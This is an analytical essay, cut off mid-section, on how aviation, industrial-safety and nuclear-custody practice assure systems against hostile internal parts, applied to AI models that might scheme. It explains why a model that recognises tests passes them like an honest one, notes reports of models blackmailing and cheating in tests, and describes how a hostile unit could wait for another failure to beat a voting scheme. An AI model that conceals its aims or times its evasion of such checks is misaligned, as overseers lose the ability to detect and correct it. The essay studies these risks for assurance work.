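# How safety-critical fields assure systems against adversaries built into the system itself

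## The claim, and what would refute it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases for systems whose failure could kill people, such as flight controls and nuclear reactors, and an evaluator reads the case before deciding whether the system may go into service. Most of a typical case concerns parts that wear out, break or contain mistakes. Some cases must also address an internal adversary, which is a part of the system, or a person with authorised access to it, that the designers assume is working against the system's purpose. Examples include a guard who wants to steal a warhead and voting machine software that changes votes.

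The subject matters to AI researchers because an advanced AI model might be an adversary inside the system it runs in. Critics of that worry answer, roughly, that it holds AI to a unique standard, since engineers in other fields never have to show that a system is safe against its own hostile parts. If the critics are right, AI developers have no precedent to copy and some reason to doubt that the standard is sensible. Otherwise, other fields may have spent decades developing methods that AI developers could use.

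### Safety cases, and why good behaviour proves little

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how developers build a safety case for a system such as an autopilot. They describe the environment and what the system must do in it, identify hazards, write safety requirements to remove or limit those hazards, and check that the requirements cover them. Then they specify the system, build it, and verify that it meets the requirements. The safety case presents this work as an argument in which a top claim ("this autopilot is safe on this aircraft") rests on smaller claims, and those rest on evidence. A sceptical reviewer can attach a "defeater", a claim that expresses a doubt, to any point in the argument. The developers must refute every defeater or accept it as a residual risk before the case is complete. The result is a judgement of how safe the system is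 (say, a chance of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per hour) and a judgement of how much confidence that figure deserves.

Scheming is a defeater that does not arise for autopilots. An AI model schemes when it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides its aims or abilities. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well, but they cannot reliably infer its aims from those numbers. So most of what they know about a model comes from observing its behaviour.

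Behavioural evidence has a specific weakness here. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to ask of any evidence how much it adds to their prior belief in a claim, and whether it supports the opposite claim too. In symbols, a passed test changes the odds that a model is scheming like this:

odds after = odds before × P(pass | scheming) / P(pass | honest)

Suppose, for illustration, that a component has a one-in-ten chance of containing a defect that would spoil one trial in a hundred. A defective component would pass 500 trials less than 1% of the time, so after 500 clean trials the chance that the defect is present drops below one in a thousand. A scheming model that recognises every test and behaves well in all of them passes as surely as an honest model would. The ratio is therefore one, and a one-in-ten chance of scheming stays at one in ten after 500 trials or 500,000. Real models would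 presumably fall somewhere in between, since a schemer might fail to recognise a test or misbehave in one by mistake. The value of the evidence then depends on how often it would make such mistakes, which the test results do not show.

### What the critics argue

Quintin Pope, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to give AI systems the aims their developers intend), made one version of the critics' argument in 2023. He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who urges alignment researchers to adopt the "security mindset", the habit in computer security of assuming that a clever opponent is looking for any flaw. Pope argued that most fields are unlike computer security, as shown by how counterintuitive most people find the security mindset, and that nobody would raise a child that way. He also argued that value alignment usually faces no adversarial intelligence. A defence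 that stops 99% of new attacks soon stops almost none because attackers adapt to it, whereas an alignment technique that works 99% of the time is close to a full solution because the training process does not adapt to defeat it. Users do attack chatbots with cunning prompts, but on Pope's account the chatbot itself is not trying to break its own rules.

Pope also conceded that a sufficiently bad alignment failure would create an adversarial intelligence, the misaligned AI, and that anyone dealing with it would be right to think like a security engineer. But Pope argued that this future possibility does not make today's research adversarial, and that researchers should aim for methods that never create a hostile system.

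The concession covers most of what a safety case has to deal with. Pope's argument is about the training process, but a safety case has to show that a particular finished model is not one of the failures. If Pope's 99% is right and no test picks out the bad 1%, every model enters service with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being hostile. Every copy runs the same model, so either all the copies are hostile or none are. Aviation's one in a billion is a chance per hour rather than per training run, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but "close to a full solution" still looks generous.

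An essay titled *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* disputes even the claim about training. It argues that training rests on assumptions about what the system will and will not learn, and that a learner more capable than its teachers may find the false ones. Suppose developers reward a programming model for performance and penalise it for security holes. If it writes a hole that the reviewers cannot see and they give it full marks, they have taught it to write invisible holes, although nobody meant any harm. Something similar happened in evolution when the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected insect populations for low adult numbers, and some of them reached low numbers by eating eggs and larvae. One reader objected that false assumptions can also wreck a nuclear reactor, with no intelligence involved, and that a clever system might notice a false assumption and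 do nothing about it. That objection seems fair. The essay gives a reason to distrust graders with blind spots, but not enough reason to expect a model to plot.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), co-founders of the AI company Mechanize, wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* in reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that technologies normally become safe when people build successive versions, try them in the real world and fix what goes wrong. They cite cars, planes, electricity and language models. OpenAI's models, they say, grew far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, observed problems and patched them. Yudkowsky and Soares object that engineers get only one try, because a system able to overpower humanity must already be safe when it reaches that point. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is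 a wide middle ground between powerless and all-powerful, where they place Microsoft, and that AI systems will spend time there, misbehaving in ways people can see and correct.

However, iteration can fix a fault only if the fault shows. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that a model's friendly talk is weak evidence about its inner state, because its makers trained it until it talked that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that one can imagine hidden malice behind any good conduct. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be poisoning everybody, but this is implausible without specific evidence of malice, and they think the same of the idea that today's models are all pretending.

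This is surely correct for cookies, but less clearly correct as a rule for institutions, some of which treat colleagues as suspects without specific evidence against any of them. The custodians of nuclear weapons, for instance, do not let one trusted person act alone, because the possible loss is so large. The size of the possible loss also matters for another of the essay's arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases of AI models blackmailing, scheming and cheating in tests as evidence of "alien drives", and Barnett and colleagues respond that such behaviour is rare and recognisably human. Perhaps so, but the insiders whom weapons custodians worry about are human too.

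The main disagreement is over whether a hostile model would reveal its hostility while it was still weak enough to correct. A model that schemes clumsily probably would, and then iteration would work much as Barnett and colleagues expect. But if models get better at concealment as fast as they improve at everything else, developers will fix only the faults they see.

### Three versions of the claim

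Neither Pope nor Barnett and colleagues write that no engineering field has to assure a system against its own parts. Pope says "most" and "usually", and exempts computer security. Barnett and colleagues describe the normal way of making technology safe without surveying the exceptions. The blunt wording is a sharpened form of what they do say, and it runs together three claims that need different evidence to refute them:

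- *No field considers an internal adversary.* A single standard that obliges engineers to count malice by insiders or components among the hazards would refute this.
- *No field requires assurance against an internal adversary.* To refute this, some authority must demand an argument that the system stays safe while the adversary does its worst, and must refuse permission, or at least have the power to, when the argument is missing.
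- *No field requires such assurance for a part whose aims are unknown and which may be present in every copy.* This is the situation of an AI model. A method that works only while most of the parts are honest leaves the claim standing, however rigorous the method is.

Counterexamples are most likely to come from fields where someone has an obvious motive to cheat from within: weapons custody, nuclear material accounting, cryptography, elections, emissions testing and online games. Aircraft computers belong on the list for a different reason. Their designers sometimes find it easier to assume that a broken part will behave in the worst possible way than to predict how it will break.

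### Where software safety standards put malice

The critics' best evidence, which neither text cites, is that the main standards for safety-critical software mostly leave malice out or make it someone else's responsibility.

Manufacturers use the DO-178C standard to show regulators that the software in civil aircraft is fit to fly. It grades software from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where a failure has no effect on safety, and it requires more thorough testing for the more critical levels. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement in the program. Level B adds every outcome of every decision, and Level A also requires testers to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. These requirements are meant to catch honest mistakes. A saboteur could write an engine controller that counts its hours in service and fails after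 two hundred, long after acceptance testing ends. Full coverage makes this harder, but the saboteur can tie the fault to particular data values instead of to a line that the testers never run. A second controller would not help, because it would run the same code and fail at the same hour.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on aircraft systems as a whole, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines an "external event" to include gusts, icing, lightning, bird strikes and baggage fires, but explicitly excludes sabotage. Manufacturers must assume that any single element within the aircraft can fail on any flight, however improbable, and must show that the failure would not be catastrophic. The FAA also treats multiple failures as a single failure unless they can be shown to be independent. Read literally, these rules would make hostile code in every flight computer a single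 failure that the aircraft has to survive. But manufacturers deal with errors in design and code through "development assurance", the planned work of finding and correcting them, which assumes that developers want the errors found.

Separate aviation documents (DO-326, DO-355 and DO-356) cover malice, which they treat as "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction", or hacking. The EU's aviation regulator made cybersecurity a mandatory part of aircraft certification in 2020, according to *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process* (Blecken, Hintze and God, 2024). In the United States, the FAA has attached special conditions to particular aircraft designs. It proposed a general rule in August 2024, but GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the rule was still not final in July 2026. Aviation therefore requires assurance against attackers, but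 its security documents define the threat as human-initiated action, so a component that turned hostile of its own accord would fall outside the definition.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, goes further than DO-178C but only recommends security analysis. According to the clauses collected in *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, engineers "shall" determine the hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action". If they find such action foreseeable, they "should" carry out a security threats analysis, and if that identifies threats they "should" carry out a vulnerability analysis, with guidance from a separate series of security standards, IEC 62443. In standards, "shall" marks an obligation and "should" a recommendation, so engineers are obliged only to identify the hazards from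 such action. The part of the standard on hardware has no security clause. The chapter's author concludes that IEC 61508 requires no specific action to make a system secure. IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, does require a security risk assessment, but the author finds that even the two standards together would not remove the weaknesses that investigators had recorded at nuclear plants, which included insiders introducing malware.

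Narrower standards follow the same pattern. The OPC Foundation, which publishes specifications for industrial communication, states in a functional safety specification that the document contains no measures against malevolent attack and that users need an IEC 62443 analysis for that. *Safety of machinery* (2023), a specification devoted to malicious actions against machine controls, excludes intentional hardware tampering, such as rewiring or swapping components.

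Part of the reason may be the way the profession divides its work. Bloomfield and Rushby give the classical definitions: safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, and security the harm the environment may do to the system. A hostile component is awkward for both, since the attack starts inside the boundary. (They do point out that people are part of the wider system and may behave maliciously.)

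The critics could fairly add that the approach has worked. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify the implementation against its requirements. The accidents come from the requirements themselves, as with the two fatal Boeing 737 crashes in which nobody had dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. That record is impressive against honest error but is weak evidence about sabotage. GAO knows of no reported successful cyberattack on aircraft electronics, which could be due to a strong process or just to luck.

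The standards provide evidence both for and against the three versions of the claim. IEC 61508 nearly refutes the version that no field considers an internal adversary, since it requires its users to count malevolent action by an insider as a hazard wherever it is foreseeable. The critics have a stronger case on required assurance. Someone who knew only functional-safety software could reasonably believe that engineers never have to prove a system safe against its own code.

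### Achiam and Byrnes on borrowing from engineering

Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, held nearly the opposite view about other fields. In 2021 Achiam wrote on Twitter that AI would get where it needed to go by adopting the safety practices common in other engineering professions, and that people worried about extinction had made a very dumb mistake by rejecting them wholesale. A year later Achiam called for a written specification of AI behaviour, with hundreds of pages on particular applications and the errors tolerable in each.

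Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied with some knowledge of these practices from five years as a physicist at an engineering firm. Colleagues there worked on guidance systems for submarine-launched missiles and on a sensor for a probe that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. According to Byrnes, they knew exactly what the device had to do and in what conditions. They used models to predict its performance from the tolerances of its components, and they tested the device against those predictions so that any mismatch would expose something they had overlooked.

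Byrnes thinks that little of this carries over directly to AI. Nobody can specify what an AI should do from hour to hour while it founds and runs an innovative company, because such an AI is valuable for doing things nobody has thought of. A list of prohibitions would not work either, since a capable system will find loopholes in the letter of a rule, and nobody knows how to engineer obedience to its spirit. Yet Byrnes also holds that these practices are the bare minimum for anything that must work the first time, as the solar probe had to. Achiam's complaint would then be better directed at the companies racing to build such systems without these practices. Byrnes uses an analogy to answer the objection that gradual progress allows trial and error: if you fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, testing one a tenth the size and then one a fifth the size does not make the full-size bomb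 safe.

Achiam and Byrnes both have in mind engineering in which the builders understand the part. Byrnes's description mentions adversaries only as a feature of the environment, alongside temperature and vibration. Neither discusses engineering that gives up on understanding a part and instead limits what it can do to the rest of the system. Some aircraft computer designs work this way. They assume a faulty computer might do anything, so they need no specification of how it will misbehave. If that approach extends to hostile parts, Achiam may be right that other fields have something useful to offer, though it isn't a long specification of good behaviour.

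### Four questions

A safety argument against an internal adversary can fail in several places. It counts as closed if it has a good answer to each of these questions.

1. *Has somebody written down the adversary's powers?* The document that does this is a threat model: a statement of what the adversary can do and how many parts it may hold. The nuclear industry has a close relative in the "design basis threat", the worst attack that a plant must withstand. Without one, "safe against insiders" has no definite meaning, and the designers can quietly shrink the adversary to fit whatever defence they have.

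2. *Does the claim hold for everything the adversary could do within those powers, or with a stated probability?* If A is the set of strategies that the threat model allows, the argument must show either that no strategy in A leads to the harm or that the chance of harm stays below some stated figure ε even for the worst strategy in A. The probability has to come from something the adversary cannot predict or steer, such as a random draw made after it has committed itself. An estimate of how likely the adversary is to misbehave does not count, since that is the very thing in doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of the stronger kind of argument: a civil reactor cannot explode like a bomb if its core does not hold enough fissile material, and no calculation of odds is necessary.

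3. *Can an outsider check the assumptions without trusting the suspect?* Every argument needs some trusted part, meaning a component, person or record that has to be honest or correct for the conclusion to follow. Trouble starts when the evidence for that honesty passes through the adversary's hands. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, reportedly recorded the plant's normal readings and played them back to the operators while the machines tore themselves apart.

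4. *Has someone accountable stated the remaining risk and accepted it?* Bloomfield and Rushby require this of every doubt that a safety case cannot refute, and GAO lists the acceptance of remaining risks among the steps in authorising a system to operate. The person who accepts the risk should be able to say how large it is and who would bear it.

An argument can pass all four tests and still rest on a threat model that assumes too weak an adversary. If the threat model assumes the adversary controls only one computer in four, or one officer in two, the argument may be closed and sound but not apply to an AI model whose copies might all share the same hidden aim.

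## Aircraft computers and Byzantine faults

Many airliners are fly-by-wire, meaning that computers read the pilot's controls and move the rudder and other surfaces, sometimes with no mechanical backup. A single computer fails far too often for this job, so designers install several and take a majority vote on their outputs. If one of three computers fails, the other two should outvote it.

Engineers at SRI International, a California research institute, found in the 1970s that this is not always true. They were working on SIFT, an experimental flight-control computer. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that one faulty processor can defeat any traditional three-processor scheme by sending conflicting information to the other two. Leslie Lamport, who often gets the credit for discovering the problem, says the SIFT team had formulated it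 before he joined SRI.

Voting on outputs works only if all the healthy computers used the same input, and each reading comes from a single device. If that device breaks, it may send 5 degrees to one computer and 50 to another, and the healthy computers will disagree even though each has calculated correctly. Connecting them all to the same wire does not prevent this, because a failing transmitter can produce a voltage between the levels for 0 and 1, which some receivers read as 0 and others as 1.

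This is a Byzantine fault, a failure in which a component may do anything at all, including telling different things to different receivers. The name comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, who imagined generals camped around an enemy city. The generals have to agree by messenger whether to attack, and some of them are traitors. (They were going to be Albanian generals, Lamport's note on the paper suggests, until a colleague pointed out that there were Albanians outside Albania.)

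### Why three units cannot tolerate one traitor

Suppose a commander sends an order to two lieutenants. They need a procedure that guarantees that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, it is the order the commander sent. In an aircraft, the commander is whichever unit supplies the input, the lieutenants are the computers that use it, and "loyal" means working properly.

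In one case, the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1, "I was told to retreat." Lieutenant 1 must still attack, because the commander is loyal.

If the commander is the traitor instead, he can send "attack" to Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2. Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports the order to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has now received the same messages as before, so must again attack. Lieutenant 2 also has an order that the other lieutenant's report contradicts, so by the same reasoning must obey the order and retreat. The two loyal lieutenants therefore act differently. More discussion would not help, since a traitor who lies consistently can keep the two situations looking alike.

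The result extends to larger groups. If six generals had a procedure for coping with two traitors, three generals could use it to cope with one traitor by each playing two of the six parts, because the traitor would control only two parts. Three generals cannot cope with one traitor, so no such procedure exists. In general, coping with f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals.

Lamport and colleagues also show that the limit holds for a weaker goal. Even if the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another, more than two-thirds of them must be loyal.

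### Four units, message by message

The problem becomes solvable with a fourth general. When there is at most one traitor, the oral-messages algorithm takes two rounds. In the first, the commander sends an order to each of the three lieutenants. In the second, each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander said. Each lieutenant then takes the majority of the three reports, counting a missing message as "retreat".

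Suppose the commander is loyal and sends "attack" to all three lieutenants, and Lieutenant 3 is the traitor. Lieutenants 1 and 2 each pass "attack" to the other two lieutenants, but Lieutenant 3 tells Lieutenants 1 and 2 "retreat". Lieutenants 1 and 2 each hold two reports of "attack" and one of "retreat", so they attack, as the commander ordered.

If the commander is the traitor instead, all three lieutenants are loyal. Suppose the commander sends "attack" to Lieutenant 1, "retreat" to Lieutenant 2 and nothing to Lieutenant 3. The lieutenants truthfully relay what they received, so all three end up with the same set of reports and will reach the same decision under any shared rule for combining them.

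| Traitor | Loyal lieutenant | From commander | From Lieutenant 1 | From Lieutenant 2 | From Lieutenant 3 | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lieutenant 3 | 1 | attack | | attack | retreat | attack |
| Lieutenant 3 | 2 | attack | attack | | retreat | attack |
| Commander | 1 | attack | | retreat | retreat | retreat |
| Commander | 2 | retreat | attack | | retreat | retreat |
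| Commander | 3 | (none) retreat | attack | retreat | | retreat |

This takes nine messages. To handle more traitors, the algorithm runs recursively, with each lieutenant relaying the order by acting as the commander in a smaller version of the same procedure. Seven generals, up to two of them traitors, need three rounds and 156 messages.

The procedure guarantees that the healthy units agree, but not that the value they agree on is correct. If the commander is a broken altimeter, all the computers will use the same wrong altitude. So designers install several altimeters, run the exchange once for each, and have every computer apply the same rule to the results, such as taking the middle value.

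### What it takes to tolerate f faults

Jaynarayan Lala and Richard Harper built computers of this kind at the Draper Laboratory in Massachusetts. Lala and Harper (1994), in *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications*, list four conditions for getting the same input to every healthy channel (one of the parallel computers) while f units misbehave in any way whatever:

- There are at least 3f + 1 fault-containment regions.
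- At least 2f + 1 disjoint paths connect the regions, so that a message travelling by every path arrives intact by most of them.
- The regions exchange the input f + 1 times.
- Their clocks stay within a known distance of one another. Otherwise a receiver could not tell a message that nobody sent from one that is merely late.

One arbitrary fault therefore requires four regions, three paths and two rounds, and two simultaneous faults require seven, five and three.

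A fault-containment region is a set of components that keeps working whatever happens outside it, and whose own faults cannot damage hardware elsewhere. It needs its own power supply and clock, and enough electrical isolation to survive a short circuit at the highest voltage in the neighbouring region. If the aircraft has to survive a weapon hit, the regions also go in separate equipment bays. Doing this for every chip would be too expensive, so a region is usually a whole computer, but some regions can be much simpler. Draper built a version with three processors and used small devices that only copied and forwarded data as the remaining regions.

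Draper engineers had independently found the 3f + 1 rule in 1973, after seeing clocks fail in ways that defeated a simple majority. They applied it only to clocks and did not realise that ordinary data could go wrong in the same way.

### What signatures change

The impossibility result depends on Lieutenant 2 being able to misreport what the commander said. If the commander signs each order and nobody can forge the signature, three generals can tolerate one traitor. A lieutenant can no longer invent an order, and a commander who signs two different orders is exposed when the lieutenants compare them. With signatures, generals can agree on an order however many traitors there are. A flight computer still has to vote on its outputs, so most of its processors must be working correctly, and the number needed to tolerate f faulty processors falls from 3f + 1 to 2f + 1.

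For aircraft, a signature can be very simple. Lamport and colleagues suggest multiplying the message by a secret odd number K and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed power of two, P. A processor that fails at random and does not have K has about one chance in P of producing a valid signature. But receivers check the signature with the inverse of K, and a clever receiver could immediately calculate K from it. Lamport and colleagues say the designer needs real cryptography against an intelligent forger.

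Lamport later complained that most engineers rejected signatures as too expensive because they assumed the signatures had to stop an intelligent adversary, when they only had to stop a random failure. *The Real Byzantine Generals* (2004), a paper by practitioners, however, states flatly that cryptography is not a useful solution in actual systems.

### The argument for assuming the worst

Components have no motives, but Lala and Harper argue that designing for one that behaves like a traitor makes it easier to show that the system is safe.

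Civil aviation's target is that each way a system can fail catastrophically should have a probability of about one in a billion per hour. *A Comparison of Bus Architectures for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Rushby, 2001) gives one derivation. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours, and no fault should destroy any of them in that time. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten ways to fail catastrophically, then each of those failures can occur at a rate of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Nobody can confirm a rate that low by running the computer and waiting for it to fail.

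A single channel fails about once in 10,000 hours. Under the traditional method, the designer lists the ways in which it might fail and provides a defence against each. Any failure missing from the list may bring down the whole system, so the proportion u of failures that the defences miss must satisfy:

10⁻⁴ × u < 10⁻⁹, so u < 10⁻⁵

The designer therefore has to convince a sceptical regulator that fewer than one in 100,000 of the faults that could occur in service would get past the defences. To show this by sampling, with 95% confidence, an engineer would have to test about 300,000 faults and find that the defences caught every one. The sample would also have to be typical of the faults that occur in service, and nobody knows how to draw one that is.

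Designers can instead assume nothing about how a broken channel behaves, allowing even for "seemingly intelligent malicious behavior". They then don't need a list of possible failures. They only have to show that there are enough regions, with enough links between them, and that the regions run the exchange correctly, which is much easier to inspect. Lala and Harper say that the extra hardware is modest, since critical systems usually have three or four channels already.

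Rushby, who later co-wrote *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, makes the same point in reply to engineers who say Byzantine faults never happen. He finds designs that tolerate Byzantine faults attractive because they make no assumptions about which kinds of fault can occur. A system that tolerates only particular kinds needs evidence that the other kinds cannot occur.

### Byzantine faults in real hardware

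Byzantine faults do occur in practice. On 13 May 2008, during fuelling for a space shuttle launch, one of the shuttle's four main computers disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later a second computer disagreed with all the others, and during troubleshooting the remaining two also disagreed with each other, so no two computers agreed. According to NASA's *Test Stories*, a 2012 page on system failures, none of the four was faulty. A diode had cracked in a unit that passed data to them, and the crack shortened some of the electrical pulses. The least sensitive receiver stopped detecting the shortened pulses first, and the others followed as the crack widened.

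Four computers are enough to tolerate one Byzantine fault, and NASA blames the software that was supposed to detect and isolate faults. Lala and Harper had written in 1994 that the shuttle had the right number of computers and connections but used the two-round exchange only for some inputs.

Researchers have also produced Byzantine faults in the laboratory, by bombarding a first-generation controller chip for the TTP/C data bus with heavy ions. TTP/C is a communication system for cars and aircraft in which each unit transmits at a scheduled time. Over many thousands of runs, the radiation made the whole system fail several times. Most often, it corrupted the chip's timing registers so that its messages went out slightly early or late. Units with fast clocks accepted an early message, but units with slow clocks rejected it. The protocol then stopped the two groups from communicating, because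 they disagreed about which messages were valid. Units in the smaller group were supposed to shut down, but the faulty chip could be in the larger group, where it kept transmitting and dividing the remaining units. The bus's clock-synchronisation algorithm could tolerate Byzantine faults, but it depended on a membership service that could not. Later chips have better protection against corrupted registers.

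On 14 June 2020, all three primary flight-control computers on a China Airlines Airbus A330 shut down as it landed at Taipei with 87 people on board. The spoilers, automatic brakes and thrust reversers failed to operate, and the crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway, according to the Aviation Safety Network. Each computer has a command channel and a monitoring channel, and it shuts down if they disagree. The channels were not synchronised closely enough, so they read different input values.

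Daniels (2022), in *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?*, argues that this was a Byzantine generals problem and that Lamport's solution would have prevented it. Kevin Driscoll, a Honeywell engineer who has collected such cases for years, agrees. Driscoll (2021), in *A real-world Byzantine failure*, adds that the A330 had suffered an earlier Byzantine failure among the same components, but the report on that failure did not recognise it as Byzantine. He expected the official fixes to make a repeat less likely without removing the underlying problem. All three computers had the same design and failed in the same landing, so adding more of them might not have helped.

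Certification has not made Byzantine tolerance universal. Lamport heard from a former Boeing employee that the company's passenger-aircraft designers had known about the problem since 1986, while its military and space-station engineers still did not understand it around 1990. Even on the Boeing 777, coverage is uneven. Driscoll says the cockpit information system, which he helped design, is fully protected. The flight controls have only a mechanism resembling signed messages, with less provable coverage. Their designers learned of the problem too late and had too little spare network capacity for the full exchange.

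### When the units fail together

The theory assumes at most f faulty units but does not give the probability that more will fail. To estimate that probability, designers assume that units fail independently. A common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail together, violates this assumption. The cause might be lightning, overheating or a mistake in software that every channel runs.

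This brings back the burden that Lala and Harper had hoped to remove. If a channel fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and one failure in 100,000 has a cause that also takes out a second channel, such double failures use up the whole budget of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The designer now has to show that fewer than one fault in 100,000 is shared between channels, rather than that fewer than one in 100,000 behaves in an unexpected way.

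Lala and Harper consider random hardware faults a solved problem, but accept that they have no comparable solution for common-mode failures, which they call the dominant cause of failure in a correctly designed Byzantine-resilient computer. Their layered approach is to avoid mistakes in design, remove the remaining ones by testing, and recover from any that appear in flight. If each layer catches 99%, only one mistake in a million gets through all three. They admit that this estimate is not rigorous. It also assumes that the layers miss different mistakes, which is another assumption of independence.

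One way to avoid shared mistakes is to write the software several times. The Airbus A320 uses different programs in different channels, and the space shuttle carried a fifth computer with separately written backup software. Boeing originally planned to use three kinds of processor programmed in three languages for the 777, but later settled on a single language and considered three compilers.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Programmers at two American universities worked from a single specification to write 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test inputs. The individual programs were very reliable, and several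 never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, far more than independence would predict. The programmers had not copied from each other, but they had found the same parts of the problem hard and sometimes made mistakes there that caused wrong answers on the same inputs.

Separately written programs can still be worth having, but an engineer cannot multiply their failure rates together to estimate the chance that they all fail at once. If honest programmers working apart produce matching failures, identical copies of one program will presumably do much worse. A vote among copies of one AI model would have the same problem.

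### Is the malice only a modelling device?

A critic could say that none of this involves a real internal adversary. On this view, the engineers are worried about hardware faults such as cracked diodes, and they call faulty components traitors because it simplifies the mathematics.

Good evidence supports this reading. Lala and Harper explicitly exclude intentional faults such as Trojan horses and time bombs, on the grounds that systems like theirs often have no security requirement. Rushby considers only physical faults, and requires other processes to show that the design contains no mistakes. The signatures described above take little computation, and a competent attacker could easily forge them.

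But the oral-messages theorem holds for every possible behaviour of up to f units, including whatever a saboteur would choose, provided that the saboteur cannot tamper with the links between the other units. If an enemy took over one of four computers, the remaining three would still agree. In that sense, the critics are wrong that engineers have no methods for dealing with hostile parts.

Rushby divides the safety argument into a proof that the system works if enough units are healthy and a statistical calculation that enough of them will be. The calculation uses the rate at which hardware wears out, so it no longer holds when faults are malicious rather than accidental, although the proof still does.

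A hostile unit could exploit this by waiting. In a four-channel system, it could behave perfectly until one of the other channels breaks down, leaving the system with two faulty units when it can tolerate only one. The other three channels break down at a combined rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, so the opportunity arises roughly 300,000 times as often as the target allows. Random faults would almost never coincide like this. The designer could restore the margin by reserving one of the f faults for the hostile unit and adding three more regions, but would first have to accept that a unit might be hostile.

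In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov extend the theory to real attackers. They treat malicious attacks, along with software bugs and operator mistakes, as a major cause of arbitrary behaviour in internet services. Their algorithm runs copies of a server, called replicas, and gives correct results as long as fewer than a third of them are faulty.

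*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro, 2001) drops the assumption of predictable timing, which suits an aircraft but not the internet. Castro points out that an attacker who can slow down a healthy replica may get the others to treat it as faulty and exclude it, which is usually easier than breaking into it. So the algorithm never relies on timing for the correctness of its answers, although it may stop answering during an attack. It also restores replicas to a clean state at regular intervals, whether or not anybody suspects them. An attacker then has to capture a third of them within a short window, perhaps a few minutes, rather than over the lifetime of the system. A file system built this way ran between 2% faster and 24% slower than ordinary versions without replication.

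Castro acknowledges that replication provides little benefit when the replicas tend to fail together, and he suggests measures such as having different people administer them. Someone who finds a vulnerability in one copy of a program has found it in every copy, and restoring the clean version restores the vulnerability. The one-third limit also appears in secret sharing when some participants cheat, and there too someone has to justify the assumption that few of them do.

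### The four questions

Aircraft designers write down what the adversary can do. Rushby wants designers of every fault-tolerant system to state the kinds of fault it must tolerate, their maximum number and how fast they arrive. A Byzantine-resilient computer must tolerate any behaviour from up to f units. The threat model excludes deliberate design faults.

Within those limits, the claim has been proved for anything a faulty unit could do. The probability that more than f units fail comes from hardware failure rates, which a broken chip cannot influence. An intelligent adversary can choose when to act and may control several units, so that probability does not apply to it.

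An outside inspector can count the regions, trace the wiring, test the isolation and read the proof without relying on anything a faulty computer transmits. But the software common to all the channels is trusted, and confidence in it rests on its makers' own development assurance. The independence of the channels is even harder to check, since Lala and Harper found no mature models for predicting common-mode failures.

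The regulator accepts the remaining risk by certifying the aircraft, with a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. It is less clear that everyone involved knew what they were accepting, because the A330 was carrying passengers with a weakness that readers of an earlier incident report had apparently failed to recognise. The safety argument holds for a limited number of units that fail independently, however strangely they behave. It also holds for a limited number of hostile units if somebody can justify the limit. Wear-and-tear statistics cannot justify it, and if every channel runs the same hostile program, the limit is already exceeded.

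## Two-person rules for nuclear weapons and airline cockpits

A two-person rule forbids anyone from acting alone on a critical item and requires two qualified people, each able to detect a wrong act by the other. Custodians of nuclear weapons assume that at most one person in each pair is hostile, and they use screening, secrecy and locks to make that assumption plausible. Designers of flight computers, by contrast, had no good way to limit how many units might be hostile.

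### What the US rule requires

US rules require at least two authorised people at any operation with a nuclear weapon, with a few exceptions such as some alert flights. Both must know the safety and security requirements. They must also understand the task well enough to notice an incorrect or unauthorised step, so a loyal guard who cannot tell a routine test from an arming procedure does not count as the second person.

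The rule is part of a programme that the Pentagon calls "surety", meaning safety, security and control taken together. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) contains four standards, which require measures to prevent:

- a nuclear explosion from a weapon that has been in an accident or that a crew has jettisoned
- deliberate arming, launch or release without proper orders
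- inadvertent arming, launch or release
- unauthorised access or actions, physical or digital, that could lead to the loss or unauthorised use of a weapon.

The second and fourth standards cover people who mean harm, including authorised personnel. The department also certifies procedures, personnel, equipment and software before anyone may use them in nuclear operations, so it can withhold permission. That goes well beyond IEC 61508, which only recommends a security analysis. However, the department defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, and says this does not imply absolute assurance.

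### What each layer assumes about the others

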